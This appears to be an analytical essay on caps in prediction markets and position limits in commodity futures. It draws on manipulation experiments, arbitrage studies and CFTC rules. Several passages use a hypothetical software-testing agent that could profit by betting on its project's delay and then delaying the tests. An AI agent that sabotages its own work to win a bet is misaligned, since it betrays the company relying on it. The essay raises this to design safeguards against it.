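A limit on deposits is looser than the 1993 limit on the amount at risk. Suppose a trader deposits $500, buys 1,000 winner-takes-all contracts at $0.50 and wins. She now has $1,000 and could bet all of it on the next election under the deposit limit alone, but only $500 under the limit on risk. Like other budget limits, these two don't cap the payout.

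In a small market, having too few other traders can restrict the payout more than the account limit does. The university issues contracts in $1 bundles, each containing one contract for every possible outcome. In July 2026, the Iowa Electronic Markets' *Market Information* page for the 2026 House market showed 2,610 bundles outstanding, so someone who owned every contract on the winning outcome would have collected $2,610.

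### Eleven random trades in 2000

In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, the economists Rhode and Strumpf (2006) describe how one of them tried to distort the Iowa prices during the 2000 presidential election by making 11 trades, roughly ten days apart, starting 110 days before the vote. The second decimal of the previous day's Dow Jones stock index determined which party each trade backed, so the trades carried no information about the candidates. Four trades were in the winner-takes-all market, three in the vote-share market and four in both.

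Each winner-takes-all trade began with $160 of purchases at the market price. The trader then placed two more orders of $80 each at nearby prices to support the new level. Vote-share trades were half as large. All trades took place in the evening, when news was scarce and few people were watching, which should have made a distortion easier to sustain.

The 11 trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of the market's total volume and more than six times the deposit limit. A deposit limit allows this because a trader can sell one position and use the money for the next.

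Thirty minutes after a trade, the price had typically moved by 2.5 cents in the winner-takes-all market and 0.3 cents in the vote-share market, or about 60% of a normal day's range. Averaged over all 11 trades, the price moved 4% in the direction of the push within half an hour. Half of this change disappeared within two hours, and all of it within twelve.

Some distortions lasted longer. Trades in the second half of the campaign moved prices by 8%, and about half of that change remained after five hours, although more people were trading by then. When the experimenter moved prices in both markets at once, an effect of about 2% lasted roughly a day. Rhode and Strumpf suggest that these trades looked more like those of an insider, who would have reason to buy in both markets.

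The two markets could also be compared to check whether other traders mistook a push for news. Both contracts depend on the same vote, so if traders had made that mistake, a push in one market should have moved the price in the other too. The other price moved by about half a percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so traders apparently recognized that the push contained no news.

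Traders were less perceptive on election night. When television networks projected that George W. Bush had won the Electoral College, his winner-takes-all contract rose to nearly $1, even though it paid on the popular vote, which he was losing. Traders did not correct the price until the next day. Confusion over the contract's wording moved the market much further than any of the experimental trades had.

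### Was $500 enough to test the market?

Berg and Rietz reply that the experimental trades were not large. A full $500 account was about a quarter of one percent of the $210,633 invested by traders with access to the 2000 market, so others could spend much more in response. Dozens of other traders had placed hundreds of bigger orders. However, a typical trade in the experiment equaled 28% of an average day's volume in the winner-takes-all market and 181% in the vote-share market.

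Berg and Rietz think the comparison supports the limit, because the limit keeps every trader small relative to the market. The limit also makes the experiment a weak test of what a rich manipulator could do. Someone with $50,000 might have kept buying for days as others sold, and trades of a few hundred dollars at a time cannot show whether the price would have held.

The bundles provide a second defense. Suppose the highest bids are $0.51 for the Democrat's contract and $0.48 for the Republican's, and a manipulator raises the Democratic bid to $0.53. Anyone can now buy a bundle from the exchange for $1 and sell its two contracts for $1.01. The trader gets the dollar back at once and can repeat the trade, so the account limit hardly slows this correction. To prevent it, the manipulator must also push the Republican price down, which takes about twice as much money.

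This defense keeps the two prices consistent with each other but not necessarily accurate. If the manipulator moves the Democrat to $0.60 and the Republican to $0.40, a bundle still sells for $1 and offers no riskless profit. Other traders would then have to rely on their own judgment to bet against the manipulator, and the $500 limit applies to them too.

### Larger trades in markets without the limit

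Rhode and Strumpf also studied markets with much larger stakes. On October 15, 2004, a contract on President Bush's re-election fell from 54 points to 10 within minutes on TradeSports, a Dublin-based exchange where 100 points meant certainty. The exchange confirmed that a single investor's trades had caused the fall. Three minutes after the selling ended, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its level before the fall. An attack on September 13 had lowered the price by 13 points, and the effect took about 45 minutes to fade.

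If the October trader had bought the contracts back immediately, he or she would have lost more than 10% of the investment. But the aim may have been publicity rather than profit, and if so, Rhode and Strumpf conclude, the trader may well have succeeded. The attack required only about $20,000 and drew coverage in *The Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. Even a brief distortion is enough to get publicity. Under Iowa's $500 limit, a trader would have needed 40 full accounts to invest $20,000.

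Bettors on Wall Street staked far more between 1880 and 1944. In 1916 they wagered $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the election campaigns spent. Party officials bet openly, and newspapers often reported accusations that they were doing so to make their candidate look stronger. In presidential races, the Democratic price rose by about 12 points around the time of an alleged Democratic manipulation and fell back sharply on the second day. When state and city races are included, the price was still above its earlier range after five days. This evidence is weaker than that from the Iowa experiment, because nobody knows which accusations were true or whether real news moved the odds.

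Prices recovered from most of these pushes whether or not the market had a small limit on stakes, so the quick recovery in Iowa is not good evidence that the $500 limit protected the market there.

### A German case and the missing comparison

Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel (2004), in *Manipulation in Political Stock Markets*, reported evidence of successful manipulation in markets on the 1999 Berlin state elections, not in the Iowa market. As Berg and Rietz describe the argument, prices can give voters the illusion that they might cast the deciding vote. A manipulator would then move a price to influence how people vote.

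The Berlin case weighs against the general claim that manipulation of political markets fails. But Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) point out in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that success is hard to judge in such historical cases, because nobody can observe how prices would have moved without the attempt. The Iowa experimenters solved this problem by choosing their trades at random, but 11 trades on one election are too few to reveal a small effect that lasts for weeks.

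### Random trades in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, a website where users create markets on almost any question. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They raised the price by five percentage points in one group, lowered it by five in another and left the third alone. This opened a ten-point gap between the raised and lowered markets, which would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the prices.

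The distortion shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, still more than half its original size.

Some markets resisted better than others.

| Type of market | Share of the push that disappeared in a week |
|---|---|
| All markets | 25% |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% |
| No trading in the previous 24 hours | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% |
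| Question not on Metaculus | 23% |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 33% |
| Number of traders below the median | 17% |

Recent trading made the clearest difference. The differences for Metaculus and for the number of traders are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi predicted, but the statistical evidence for them is weaker. A forecast on another site gives traders a reason to distrust a sudden price change. Presidential elections have polls as well as rival markets, which may help explain why the Iowa prices recovered much faster.

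The Manifold markets in the experiment were also smaller than Iowa's, with an average of 27 traders. They used play money that traders could turn into charitable donations but not into cash. The experimenters excluded any market where the push would have cost more than $2 at the donation rate, so a $500 limit would not restrain a manipulator in markets this thin.

The effect persisted with real money. In a follow-up from December 2024 to February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points in 110 Manifold markets whose currency traders could redeem for dollars. The gap between prices in the two groups narrowed but was still present on each of the six days with complete data. The average push cost $15.72 and the largest $175, so one $500 Iowa account could have paid for about 30 average pushes.

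Their model suggests why prices recover only partly. Traders who disagree with the new price bet against it, but they are risk-averse and have limited funds, so they stop before fully reversing the push. Some may also take the new price as evidence and change their minds. In the basic simulation, 11 traders have 100 units of money each and learn nothing from the price. Pushing the price from 50% to 55% costs an outsider about 106 units under the simulation's pricing rule, slightly more than one trader's funds, yet the 11 traders together reverse only about 40% of the push.

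That result matters for choosing a cap because a cap limits the traders who would reverse a manipulator's push as well as the manipulator. Adding traders does not have this drawback, and in the simulations it made prices recover faster and more completely. A low cap is therefore more likely to protect prices in a market with many independent traders than in a small one, such as a company's internal market on a software deadline.

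Rasooly and Rozzi expect that a price push of a given size might last even longer in a very large market, because reversing it would cost more and because other traders would see an expensive trade as better informed. They have not tested this. Their experiment used one modest push per market, and they think repeated trades of varying sizes could have a larger effect.

### Moving a price and changing an election

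All these experiments concern price manipulation. They show that small traders can move prices, briefly in a busy election market and for months in a quiet one. They provide little evidence on whether a cap deters outcome manipulation, because none of the traders was trying to change the event to win a bet.

A distorted price could in principle change an election by influencing voters. In 1916 Democrats complained that money was flowing to Wall Street to lengthen the odds against Woodrow Wilson and sway farmers in upstate New York. But Berg and Rietz note that researchers have long disagreed about which way this influence would go. Before the 1996 election, Bill Clinton led Bob Dole by as much as 18.7 points in the Iowa vote-share market. That lead might have discouraged Dole's supporters from voting or made Clinton's supporters complacent. A cap makes this kind of influence harder to attempt,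 at least for someone without extra accounts. However, anyone attempting it would want a particular candidate to win and would not care about the profit on the contracts.

For a trader who does want the profit, $500 is too little to matter in a national election. It buys 1,000 vote-share contracts at $0.50 each, and each percentage point added to the candidate's share earns the trader $10. A point was about 1.27 million votes in 2012, when nearly 127 million people voted for the two main candidates. With winner-takes-all contracts at the same price, raising the candidate's chance of victory by ten points would be worth $100. Even a trader with 100 times the limit would gain only $1,000 from moving the vote by a point. Changing a national result costs so much more than this that Iowa traders would have no financial reason to try it even under a far higher limit. The fact that they haven't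 tried is therefore not evidence that the $500 limit works.

The same account could be too large for an event that is easy to influence. The software agent needs 667 contracts to profit from delaying its project, and with $500 it could buy them at any price up to about $0.75 each.

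## PredictIt and the $850 limit

PredictIt, a political prediction market that Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand launched in 2014, followed the Iowa model but let traders invest more and offered many more contracts. Its prices were often inconsistent with one another. Sethi (2016) pointed out that in April 2016 the contracts on which party would win the US presidency implied probabilities that added up to 108%. A trader who noticed the error could put no more than $850 into any one contract.

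### The rules and the regulator's reasons

In its request to the CFTC, Victoria University of Wellington (2014) justified the $850 limit by inflation, since $500 in 1992 had the same buying power as $844.99 in 2014. It also asked to admit 5,000 traders, compared with Iowa's 2,000 per election. It argued that a single user can skew the price of a thinly traded contract. An outside company would check traders' identities, partly to stop people from using multiple accounts to deposit more than the limit.

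CFTC staff agreed in October 2014, reasoning that the changes would make the forecasts more accurate while keeping the market small and nonprofit. Two years earlier, the CFTC had prohibited much larger election contracts on Nadex, a commercial exchange. The staff said that because of PredictIt's low caps, its contracts lacked "the same potential for compromising the integrity of elections" (CFTC, 2014). They therefore relied on the cap to prevent outcome manipulation, but they didn't estimate how large a stake would be dangerous.

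In August 2022, CFTC staff withdrew their permission (CFTC, 2022). According to PredictIt (2025), nearly three years of litigation followed, ending in July 2025 with a judgment in the market's favor. That month the CFTC also issued new terms, which removed the limit of 5,000 traders and tied the investment limit to the amount one person may give a federal candidate per election. That amount was then $3,500 and rises with inflation every two years.

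The market's lawyer had told the staff that popular contracts filled up, so newcomers could not enter and the contracts stopped trading at market prices. The staff were satisfied that the investment limit alone would keep the market small. They raised that limit to make trading easier and to reflect inflation since 2014, but US consumer prices had risen by only a little over a third, which would have justified a limit of about $1,150. The staff did not explain why the legal maximum for a campaign donation should also be a safe maximum for a bet, and their letter does not discuss manipulation.

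Both limits cap how much a trader can spend, so a trader can still buy many contracts on an unlikely event. At $0.05 a contract, $850 buys 17,000 contracts and $3,500 buys 70,000. Raising the event's probability by ten percentage points would be worth $1,700 to a trader at the old limit and $7,000 at the new one. Neither sum would be enough to change a presidential election, but PredictIt may also list contracts on whether an official will leave office or a legislator will introduce a bill.

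### Prices that added up to more than a dollar

Only one candidate can win an election, so if each candidate's contract pays $1 for a win, the contracts' prices should add up to no more than $1. Stershic and Gujral (2020), in *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets*, measured how often prices on PredictIt and the Iowa Electronic Markets broke this rule. Arbitrage, which is trading on inconsistent prices for a riskless profit, normally corrects them.

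On April 6, 2016, the highest bids for eight possible presidents on PredictIt added up to $1.21. A trader could bet against a candidate by buying a "no" contract, which paid $1 if that candidate lost. One "no" contract on each of the eight cost $6.79 in total. At least seven of them were certain to pay out, returning $7 or more, a profit of at least 21 cents before fees.

The table shows how long such errors lasted. The last column gives the number of days on which a set of bets against every candidate would have earned more than 10 cents after PredictIt's fee on profits.

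| Market | Days observed | Days with total price above $1.10 | Days with arbitrage profit above 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredictIt, 2016 president | 782 | 640 | 407 |
| PredictIt, 2016 Republican nomination | 664 | 479 | 380 |
| PredictIt, 2016 Democratic nomination | 664 | 347 | 250 |
| Iowa, 2016 president | 707 | 4 | 4 |
| Iowa, 2016 Republican nomination | 176 | 7 | 7 |
| Iowa, 2016 Democratic nomination | 183 | 2 | 2 |
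| PredictIt, 2020 president | 462 | 289 | 0 |
| PredictIt, 2020 Democratic nomination | 462 | 349 | 14 |

Stershic and Gujral had only each day's closing prices, so some of the gaps they counted may not have been open to traders. This limitation could matter for a gap of a day or two, but the total price of the 2016 presidential contracts stayed more than 20 cents too high for 385 days in a row.

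### Fees, margin rules and the cap

Since Iowa's limit was even lower than PredictIt's, a low limit alone cannot explain the difference. PredictIt also took 10% of the profit on each winning contract without deducting losses on the others, while Iowa charges no such fee. In the April example, the fee reduced the arbitrage profit from 21 cents to 9.1 cents. If the cheapest candidate trades at one cent and a trader buys equal numbers of each "no" contract, the total price has to exceed $1.11 before the trade makes a profit. A total of 108% could therefore persist even in a market with no cap. Stershic and Gujral calculate that if PredictIt charged its fee on a set's combined profit, arbitrage would push the total price down to $1.

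PredictIt's margin rules also affected arbitrage. Until October 2015, a trader had to pay the full price of every contract, so the set in the example would have tied up $6.79 until the election to earn 21 cents. PredictIt then began requiring traders to put up only the most they could lose across linked contracts. Since the set could not lose money, it needed almost no funds, and the trader received the guaranteed profit at once. Adjusted for trading volume and the number of contracts, arbitrage profits fell by about 55 cents per set after the change. This before-and-after comparison may include the effects of other changes around that time.

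The cap remained at $850 throughout, so the largest errors also depended on the margin rules. After the new rules took effect, however, the cap was the main limit on how often a trader could repeat a profitable trade. In April 2016, a trader who bought the best mix of "no" contracts could earn 13 cents per set after the fee, but would reach the cap after making about $113. With Iowa's bundles, a trader can repeat the same kind of arbitrage without reaching the limit, because she keeps no contracts afterward.

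Heavier trading did not improve PredictIt's prices either. Arbitrage profits were about 2.4 cents higher per set when volume was ten times higher. The cap may explain this, because it let each experienced trader correct only a small part of the error. Another possible explanation is that popular contracts attracted inexperienced traders.

The comparison with Iowa is also weakened by the number of contracts, since PredictIt listed 21 Republican candidates for the 2016 nomination and Iowa listed only four, plus a contract on the rest of the field. Each additional candidate on PredictIt was associated with 3.7 cents more arbitrage profit, perhaps partly because no contract could trade below one cent. Stershic and Gujral think the fee and the cap together probably helped the pricing errors last, but they call for more research to establish the causes.

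### Who the cap holds back

A trader who holds equal numbers of "no" contracts on every listed candidate receives the same amount whichever of them wins, so she has no reason to interfere with the election. PredictIt's cap restricts her anyway. An exchange could avoid this by subtracting offsetting positions before it applies the cap.

The $850 limit can make it harder for traders to correct a price by betting against it. Suppose the evidence gives a candidate a 5% chance, but enthusiasts have bid the price up to $0.10. With $850, an enthusiast can buy 8,500 "yes" contracts, each of which pays $1 if the candidate wins. A skeptic has to pay $0.90 for each "no" contract and can buy only 944, so it takes nine skeptics at the cap to match one enthusiast. At a price of $0.50, it takes only one. A cap on spending weakens correction most when traders overprice an unlikely outcome. A cap on the number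 of contracts would let one skeptic match one enthusiast at any price, though in this example the skeptic would need nine times as much money as the enthusiast.

The limit on the number of traders made wrong prices even harder to correct, because new skeptics could not enter a full market. Stershic and Gujral suggest that inexperienced traders may have taken places that experienced ones would have used. Removing this limit in 2025 let in more people who could correct prices, without increasing anyone's stake.

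### One event, several contracts

Iowa applied its $500 limit to a trader's whole account, according to Stershic and Gujral, while PredictIt applied its $850 limit to each contract separately. A trader could therefore make several bets on nearly the same event. The table below assumes a race between two candidates, A and B, in which every contract costs $0.50. The stake is the difference between what the trader receives if A wins and what the trader receives if B wins.

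| Contracts bought | Money spent | Received if A wins | Received if B wins | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes on A | $850 | $1,700 | $0 | $1,700 |
| Yes on A and no on B | $1,700 | $3,400 | $0 | $3,400 |
| Yes on A, no on B, and the same bets on their parties | $3,400 | $6,800 | $0 | $6,800 |
| Yes on A and yes on B | $1,700 | $1,700 | $1,700 | $0 |

The second and fourth traders both spend $1,700, but one has doubled her stake in the outcome and the other has no stake in it. PredictIt's limit allows both positions because neither trader has more than $850 in any contract. With a limit of $3,500, the third trader could spend $14,000 and receive $28,000 if A won.

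Adding candidates does not multiply the stake in the same way. Suppose a nomination race has 21 candidates, and a trader buys one "no" contract on each of A's 20 rivals. She receives $20 if A wins and $19 if a rival wins, so the 20 contracts together add only $1 to her stake in A's victory, the same as one "yes" contract on A. An exchange that added up the money in her 20 contracts would greatly overstate her stake in the result.

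A trader who wants A to win the presidency can also add to their stake less obviously, by betting on A's party to win a closely contested state or on A's margin of victory. These bets often pay off together, but not always, so the exchange has to estimate how closely the outcomes are connected in order to measure the combined stake. *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets* (2026) identifies 1.9 million logical relations among more than 255,000 contracts, using exchanges' data and the wording of the contracts' rules. An exchange could use a similar list to find bets that the same event would settle. It would still have to estimate looser connections, such as the chance that a candidate who wins one state also wins another.

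Identity checks don't solve this problem, because all the contracts can be in one account. In a company's internal market, an agent might be limited to 500 contracts on whether a project will miss its deadline and 500 on whether it will miss the end of the quarter. If delaying the tests raises the probability of both by the same amount, the agent can hold 1,000 contracts that gain from the same delay. It needs only 667 to make the $200 delay worthwhile.

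### Markets with much larger limits

Kalshi, a US exchange that the CFTC regulates, sets a different limit for each contract. In October 2024 it advertised that individuals could trade up to $7 million per contract on the presidential election, and companies and investment firms up to $100 million. Polymarket had no binding limit per trader, and its users traded under pseudonyms.

PredictIt's markets did better than Kalshi's and Polymarket's in the 2024 election, which suggests that small limits don't seriously damage forecasts. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) studied more than 2,500 political markets on PredictIt, Kalshi, Polymarket and the Iowa Electronic Markets during the last five weeks of the campaign. They found that on the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

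Part of the difference in accuracy comes from what people were betting on. Kalshi and especially Polymarket offered more contracts on niche questions, such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether a candidate would use a certain word in a speech, and these markets were the least accurate. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that after Clinton and Huang accounted for contract type, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly from each other, but PredictIt was still more accurate than both. Markets with more trading were no more accurate than others of the same type.

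This result still does not isolate the effect of the cap, because the exchanges also differed in their fees, identity checks and users. All the data come from one election, in which a strong national result for one party could settle many contracts at once, so 2,500 markets provide much less evidence than 2,500 independent events would. The measure is also crude if, as Good Authority explains it, a market succeeds whenever the outcome priced above $0.50 happens, since a correct price of $0.51 then counts as much as one of $0.99. A market can also do well on this test when its prices add up to $1.10, because the excess usually doesn't change which outcome is the favorite.

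Prices were also inconsistent in markets with large limits. The prices of contracts on Kamala Harris and Donald Trump should have added up to $1, but they did not on 62 of the 65 days before the election. *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets* simulates a trader who exploits every inconsistency among related Polymarket contracts and reuses the money as the contracts settle. This trader would have earned a riskless 3.5% a week after fees. The opportunities lasted longer where related contracts were harder to find and more expensive to trade. Raising PredictIt's cap would therefore not necessarily remove its pricing errors.

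The best-known example of what a market without a cap allows is a French trader's bets on Trump in 2024. He used several Polymarket accounts and had bet about $45 million in total by late October. His bets temporarily raised Trump's odds, according to news reports cited in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*.

The rise in the odds does not show that the trader was manipulating the price, because anyone who thinks a contract is too cheap raises its price by buying it. Trump's victory does not reveal the trader's motive either, because the bets would have paid off whatever their purpose. With a limit of $3,500, the trader would have needed about 12,900 fully funded accounts to put the same amount into one contract. That limit would have prevented nearly all of his effect on the price, whether he was spreading a false impression or contributing good information.

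### A simulated market with one rich trader

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, released in January 2026, simulates 100 ordinary traders who start with between $100 and $1,000 each and bet on an election over 100 periods. In every period, each trader receives an imprecise but unbiased signal of the candidates' true standing and combines it with their previous belief. The traders then bet according to their beliefs, money and attitude to risk, without considering how their own orders affect the price. The price rises when they want to buy more contracts than they want to sell.

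The researchers then added one much richer trader, a "whale", who always valued the contract at $0.60 although its expected value was $0.50. They varied the whale's share of the money in the market in steps of ten percentage points and ran 100 simulations for each share. The whale needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error.

A formula explains why the share matters. In a simplified version of the model, the size of a trader's order is proportional to the trader's budget and to the difference between the trader's belief and the price. Purchases and sales balance when the price equals the average belief, weighted by budget. If the ordinary traders are right on average, then

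error in the price = whale's share of the money × error in the whale's belief.

A trader with 40% of the money who overestimates the candidate's chance by 10 percentage points therefore raises the price by 4 points. The same error by a trader with 5% of the money raises it by half a point.

The formula assumes that everyone's budget stays the same, so in theory the error lasts as long as the whale keeps betting. In the simulations, well-informed traders earned more when a whale was present. Such profits gradually move money away from a whale who is wrong and can attract people who correct the price. A cap on every trader reduces these profits along with the whale's influence.

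How long a distortion lasts depends mainly on how the other traders learn. If they give their old beliefs 30% of the weight in each period, an average of 9% of their initial error remains after two periods. If they give their old beliefs 90%, 81% remains. The researchers also tested traders who partly copied the market price, in a market where the whale had 30% of the money. Weak or moderate copying had little effect on the recovery, but when traders relied entirely on the price, the price recovered more slowly and swung up and down. Better access to independent information therefore shortens a distortion, but the model's periods don't correspond to days or weeks, so they can't be used to predict how long a real distortion would last.

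The 40% threshold also depends on favorable assumptions. The ordinary traders in that test were highly informed and received fresh evidence in every period. Where evidence is scarce, as in the quiet Manifold markets that Rasooly and Rozzi studied, a much smaller trader can move the price for weeks. The whale in the simulation had no outside stake. A political donor who wanted to influence news coverage might keep spending after an ordinary trader would have stopped.

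The researchers did not simulate a cap on each trader, but their formula gives a rough estimate of its effect. If each trader could bring at most $850 to this market, the whale would have about 1.6% of the money, and a 10-point error in the whale's belief would move the price by less than 0.2 points. The researchers suggest considering limits on trade sizes or budgets in election markets where regulators can enforce them. Enforcement would have to include identity checks, because a whale with about 42 accounts of $850 each would again have 40% of the money.

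## US position limits in commodity futures

US regulators tie each position limit in commodity futures to the size of the market, whereas PredictIt's $3,500 limit is the same for every contract. The regulators exempt businesses that use futures to protect themselves against price changes, and they add up the positions in accounts with the same owner. Federal limits on some farm contracts have existed for decades, but economists still disagree about whether such limits do more good than harm.

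### Futures, delivery and corners

A futures contract is a commitment to buy or sell a good on a later date at a price agreed now. The exchange standardizes everything except the price. *Squeezes, Corpses, and the Anti-Manipulation Provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act* (Pirrong, 1994) describes a contract that obliges the seller to deliver 5,000 bushels of soybeans in Chicago in November 1995. The seller may deliver in Toledo or St. Louis instead, with the price adjusted by a fixed amount for each city. Exchanges offer such choices largely to deter manipulation, because the choices increase the supply that sellers can draw on.

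Traders can leave the market before delivery by making the opposite trade, and they close at least 95% of contracts this way. Open interest is the number of contracts open at a given time. Deliverable supply is the amount of the good that meets the contract's terms and that sellers could reasonably bring to the delivery point in time. Open interest can be much larger than deliverable supply because few traders intend to deliver anything.

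A corner exploits this difference. When a trader with a large share of the contracts demands delivery, sellers have to fetch the good from farther away at rising cost. In Pirrong's example, the normal price is $8 a unit, but the cost of obtaining one more unit has risen to $10. The remaining sellers will then pay $10 to get out of their contracts, which gives the manipulator an extra $2 on each unit. Afterward, the manipulator has to dispose of the delivered goods in a place that now has too many of them. Traders call this "burying the corpse", and the loss on these goods is part of the cost of manipulating.

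### How large a position the rules allow

Congress first authorized federal limits in 1936, and for decades they covered nine farm contracts. The CFTC adopted a broader rule in 2011, but a court struck it down the next year. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2021), the court found that the CFTC had not shown the limits to be "necessary" or "appropriate" to prevent manipulation and excessive speculation. The CFTC adopted the present rule in October 2020 by three votes to two (CFTC, 2020). As of August 2026, the provisions on limits and hedging in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on Positions* had not been amended since that rule was published in January 2021.

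The rule covers 25 contracts: the original nine, seven more on farm products, five on metals and four on energy. The CFTC's guide to the rule, *Position Limits for Derivatives*, explains that all 25 have a limit in the spot month, the last stretch of trading before a contract expires. The CFTC sets this limit at or below 25% of estimated deliverable supply. It checks the exchange data used in these estimates, according to the law firm Katten's *CFTC Adopts New Rules on Position Limits for Derivatives*.

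Only the original nine contracts have federal limits in other months. The limit is generally 10% of the first 50,000 contracts of open interest and 2.5% of the rest. With open interest of 200,000, the calculation is:

10% × 50,000 + 2.5% × 150,000 = 5,000 + 3,750 = 8,750 contracts.

An older formula, still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), moved to the lower rate after 25,000 contracts and would have given a limit of 6,875. Under the current formula, the limit becomes a smaller share of the market as open interest grows, falling from 10% at 50,000 contracts to about 4.4% at 200,000. The current corn limit corresponds to open interest of about 2.2 million contracts and is less than 3% of that total.

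| Contract | Federal limit in the spot month | Federal limit in other months |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 1,200 | 57,800 |
| Soybeans | 1,200 | 27,300 |
| Gold | 6,000 | None |
| Crude oil | 6,000, falling to 4,000 | None |
| Palladium | 50 | None |

Where no federal limit applies outside the spot month, the exchange must set its own limit or an accountability level. A trader who exceeds an accountability level must answer the exchange's questions and, if asked, stop buying or reduce the position.

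The limit drops sharply in the spot month, which is when a trader could corner the market. A trader who holds 50,000 December corn contracts in spring cannot yet squeeze sellers, because they need not deliver the grain until December. By then, the same position could be many times the deliverable supply. A company could likewise lower the software-testing agent's cap when the agent gains control of the test schedule. This works less well if the agent can influence the outcome from the day it starts trading.

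Physical-delivery and cash-settled contracts have separate spot-month limits, and a trader may not net one position against the other. Otherwise, a trader could buy 5,000 soybean contracts for delivery, sell 3,800 cash-settled ones and report a net position of 1,200, which is within the limit. The CFTC's formula implies a deliverable supply of at least 4,800 contracts, so this trader might be able to claim all of it. But separate limits also let a trader hold 1,200 contracts of each kind on the same side of the market. Cornering the market with the physical-delivery contracts would then raise the payout on the cash-settled ones too.

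Natural gas has looser rules. The limit of 2,000 cash-settled contracts applies separately on each exchange, and again to swaps, which are private contracts between two parties. *Little News is Good News* (2026), a presentation by the trade association FIA, calculates that with three exchanges a trader could hold 8,000 cash-settled contracts plus 2,000 for delivery. A trader who holds no contracts for delivery may have 10,000 cash-settled contracts on each exchange and another 10,000 in swaps, or 40,000 in all. This exemption lets traders hold a larger stake in the price if they give up contracts for delivery, which are one means of moving it.

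Besides the 25 contracts, the limits cover futures linked to them and "economically equivalent" swaps, but the industry and the regulator disagree about which swaps are equivalent. FIA's analysis excludes any cash-settled swap based on the price of a contract that ends in delivery. CFTC staff informally took a broader view in 2022. In December 2022, FIA and another trade group petitioned the CFTC to settle the question, but it had not acted by March 2026. Companies have therefore had to decide for themselves whether some of their stakes count toward the limits.

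### The exemption for hedgers

A hedger uses futures to offset a price risk it already has. For example, a grain merchant with five million bushels of soybeans in storage might sell 1,000 contracts. If the price falls by $1, the merchant loses $5 million on the soybeans and gains about $5 million on the contracts. A limit that counted only the contracts would treat the merchant as a large speculator, even though the merchant's combined stake in the price is close to zero.

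The regulations therefore let a position exceed the federal limit if it passes three tests. It must substitute for a transaction in the physical good, it must be an economically appropriate way to reduce a business's price risks, and it must arise from a possible change in the value of something the business owns, owes or provides, or will in the future. The rule lists common hedges that are automatically exempt from the federal limit, such as hedges of stored goods and of crops a farmer expects to harvest. The trader still needs the exchange's approval to exceed the exchange's own limit.

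For an unlisted hedge, one application to the exchange can cover both limits. The CFTC then has ten business days to object, or two if the need was sudden. A business that unexpectedly needs a larger hedge can exceed the limit first and apply within five business days. Banks and funds used to receive exemptions for managing the risk of financial products such as commodity index funds, but the rule ended those exemptions in January 2023.

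Hedgers are often the traders best able to manipulate prices. A grain merchant owns storage, knows where the grain is, and can buy or withhold it. Exempting hedgers from position limits is safe to the extent that the merchant's losses on its physical business would cancel its gains on its contracts. This offset fails if the merchant can push up the settlement price of its contracts for a few days without affecting the value of most of its grain.

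### Whose positions count together

Under the aggregation rule, a trader must add to its own position every account whose trading it controls or in which it owns 10% or more. If the limit is 10,000 contracts, a firm that holds 7,000 and owns 10% of a company that holds 4,000 is over the limit, with a total of 11,000. If it owned 9%, the firm would count only its own 7,000, unless it controlled the company's trading or had an agreement with it.

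People who act together under an express or implied agreement count as one person. The spot-month limit depends on this rule because four traders who each hold 25% of deliverable supply can together claim all of it. A trader must also combine accounts it holds or controls with substantially identical trading strategies, even if an exemption would otherwise let it keep them separate. This requirement could matter for copies of the same trading software.

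There are eight exemptions from aggregation. The broadest covers a company that the trader partly or wholly owns but that trades independently. Neither side may know the other's trading decisions, and they must develop their trading systems separately. They also need written procedures and separate premises to keep their information separate. They may not share the employees who decide on trades, or let those employees see the other side's positions through a risk-management system. Another exemption covers investment firms whose clients' accounts are run by an independent manager. It does not apply to physically delivered contracts in the spot month, when several independently managed accounts could together corner the market.

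The regulation requires most companies that use these exemptions to file a notice certifying that they meet the conditions, but in practice they file only when asked. CFTC staff first waived the requirement in 2017 and in July 2025 extended the waiver until the CFTC adopts a new rule. The CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) confirms that traders do not submit these notices. The CFTC therefore does not routinely receive a list of the related accounts that companies have chosen to count separately.

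### Manipulation through the settlement price

When futures settle in cash, a manipulator can move the settlement price instead of cornering the good. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2021) gives the example of futures that pay according to an index of natural gas prices in Houston. The index reflects trades in about 1.4 trillion British thermal units of gas a week. For many delivery months, the open contracts represent more than 75 trillion, about 54 times as much.

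A trader with 1% of the open contracts gains $7,500 for every cent that the index rises. Suppose she buys 140,000 units of gas, a tenth of a week's trading, and resells them at a loss of 5 cents each. She loses $7,000 on the gas, so she still profits overall if buying it raises the index by even one cent.

Federal limits probably would not stop her. The Houston contract appears to be a contract on the price difference between two locations, and federal limits exclude such contracts unless a trader uses them to evade the limits deliberately. Any limit would have to come from the exchange.

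Zhang's model shows how such incentives affect a whole market. A few spot traders can trade both the contracts and the physical good. Each has some exposure to the good's true value and buys contracts to hedge it. A much larger hedger buys contracts but cannot trade the good. Everyone trades contracts with a market maker who is indifferent to risk and so accepts any quantity at the expected price. The spot traders then learn the true value and trade the good in an auction, whose price settles the contracts.

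If the spot traders ignored their influence on the price, the auction price would equal the true value and the contracts would be perfect hedges. But a trader who owns contracts gains from a higher price and therefore bids for more of the good. In equilibrium, she increases her bid by her number of contracts divided by *n* − 1. With five traders, someone who holds contracts on 1,000 units bids for 250 more units than she otherwise would. The resulting error in the settlement price is

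(sum of the spot traders' contracts) / (*n* × (*n* − 2) × *κ*),

where *κ* is the number of units each trader would willingly store for every dollar by which the price falls below the true value.

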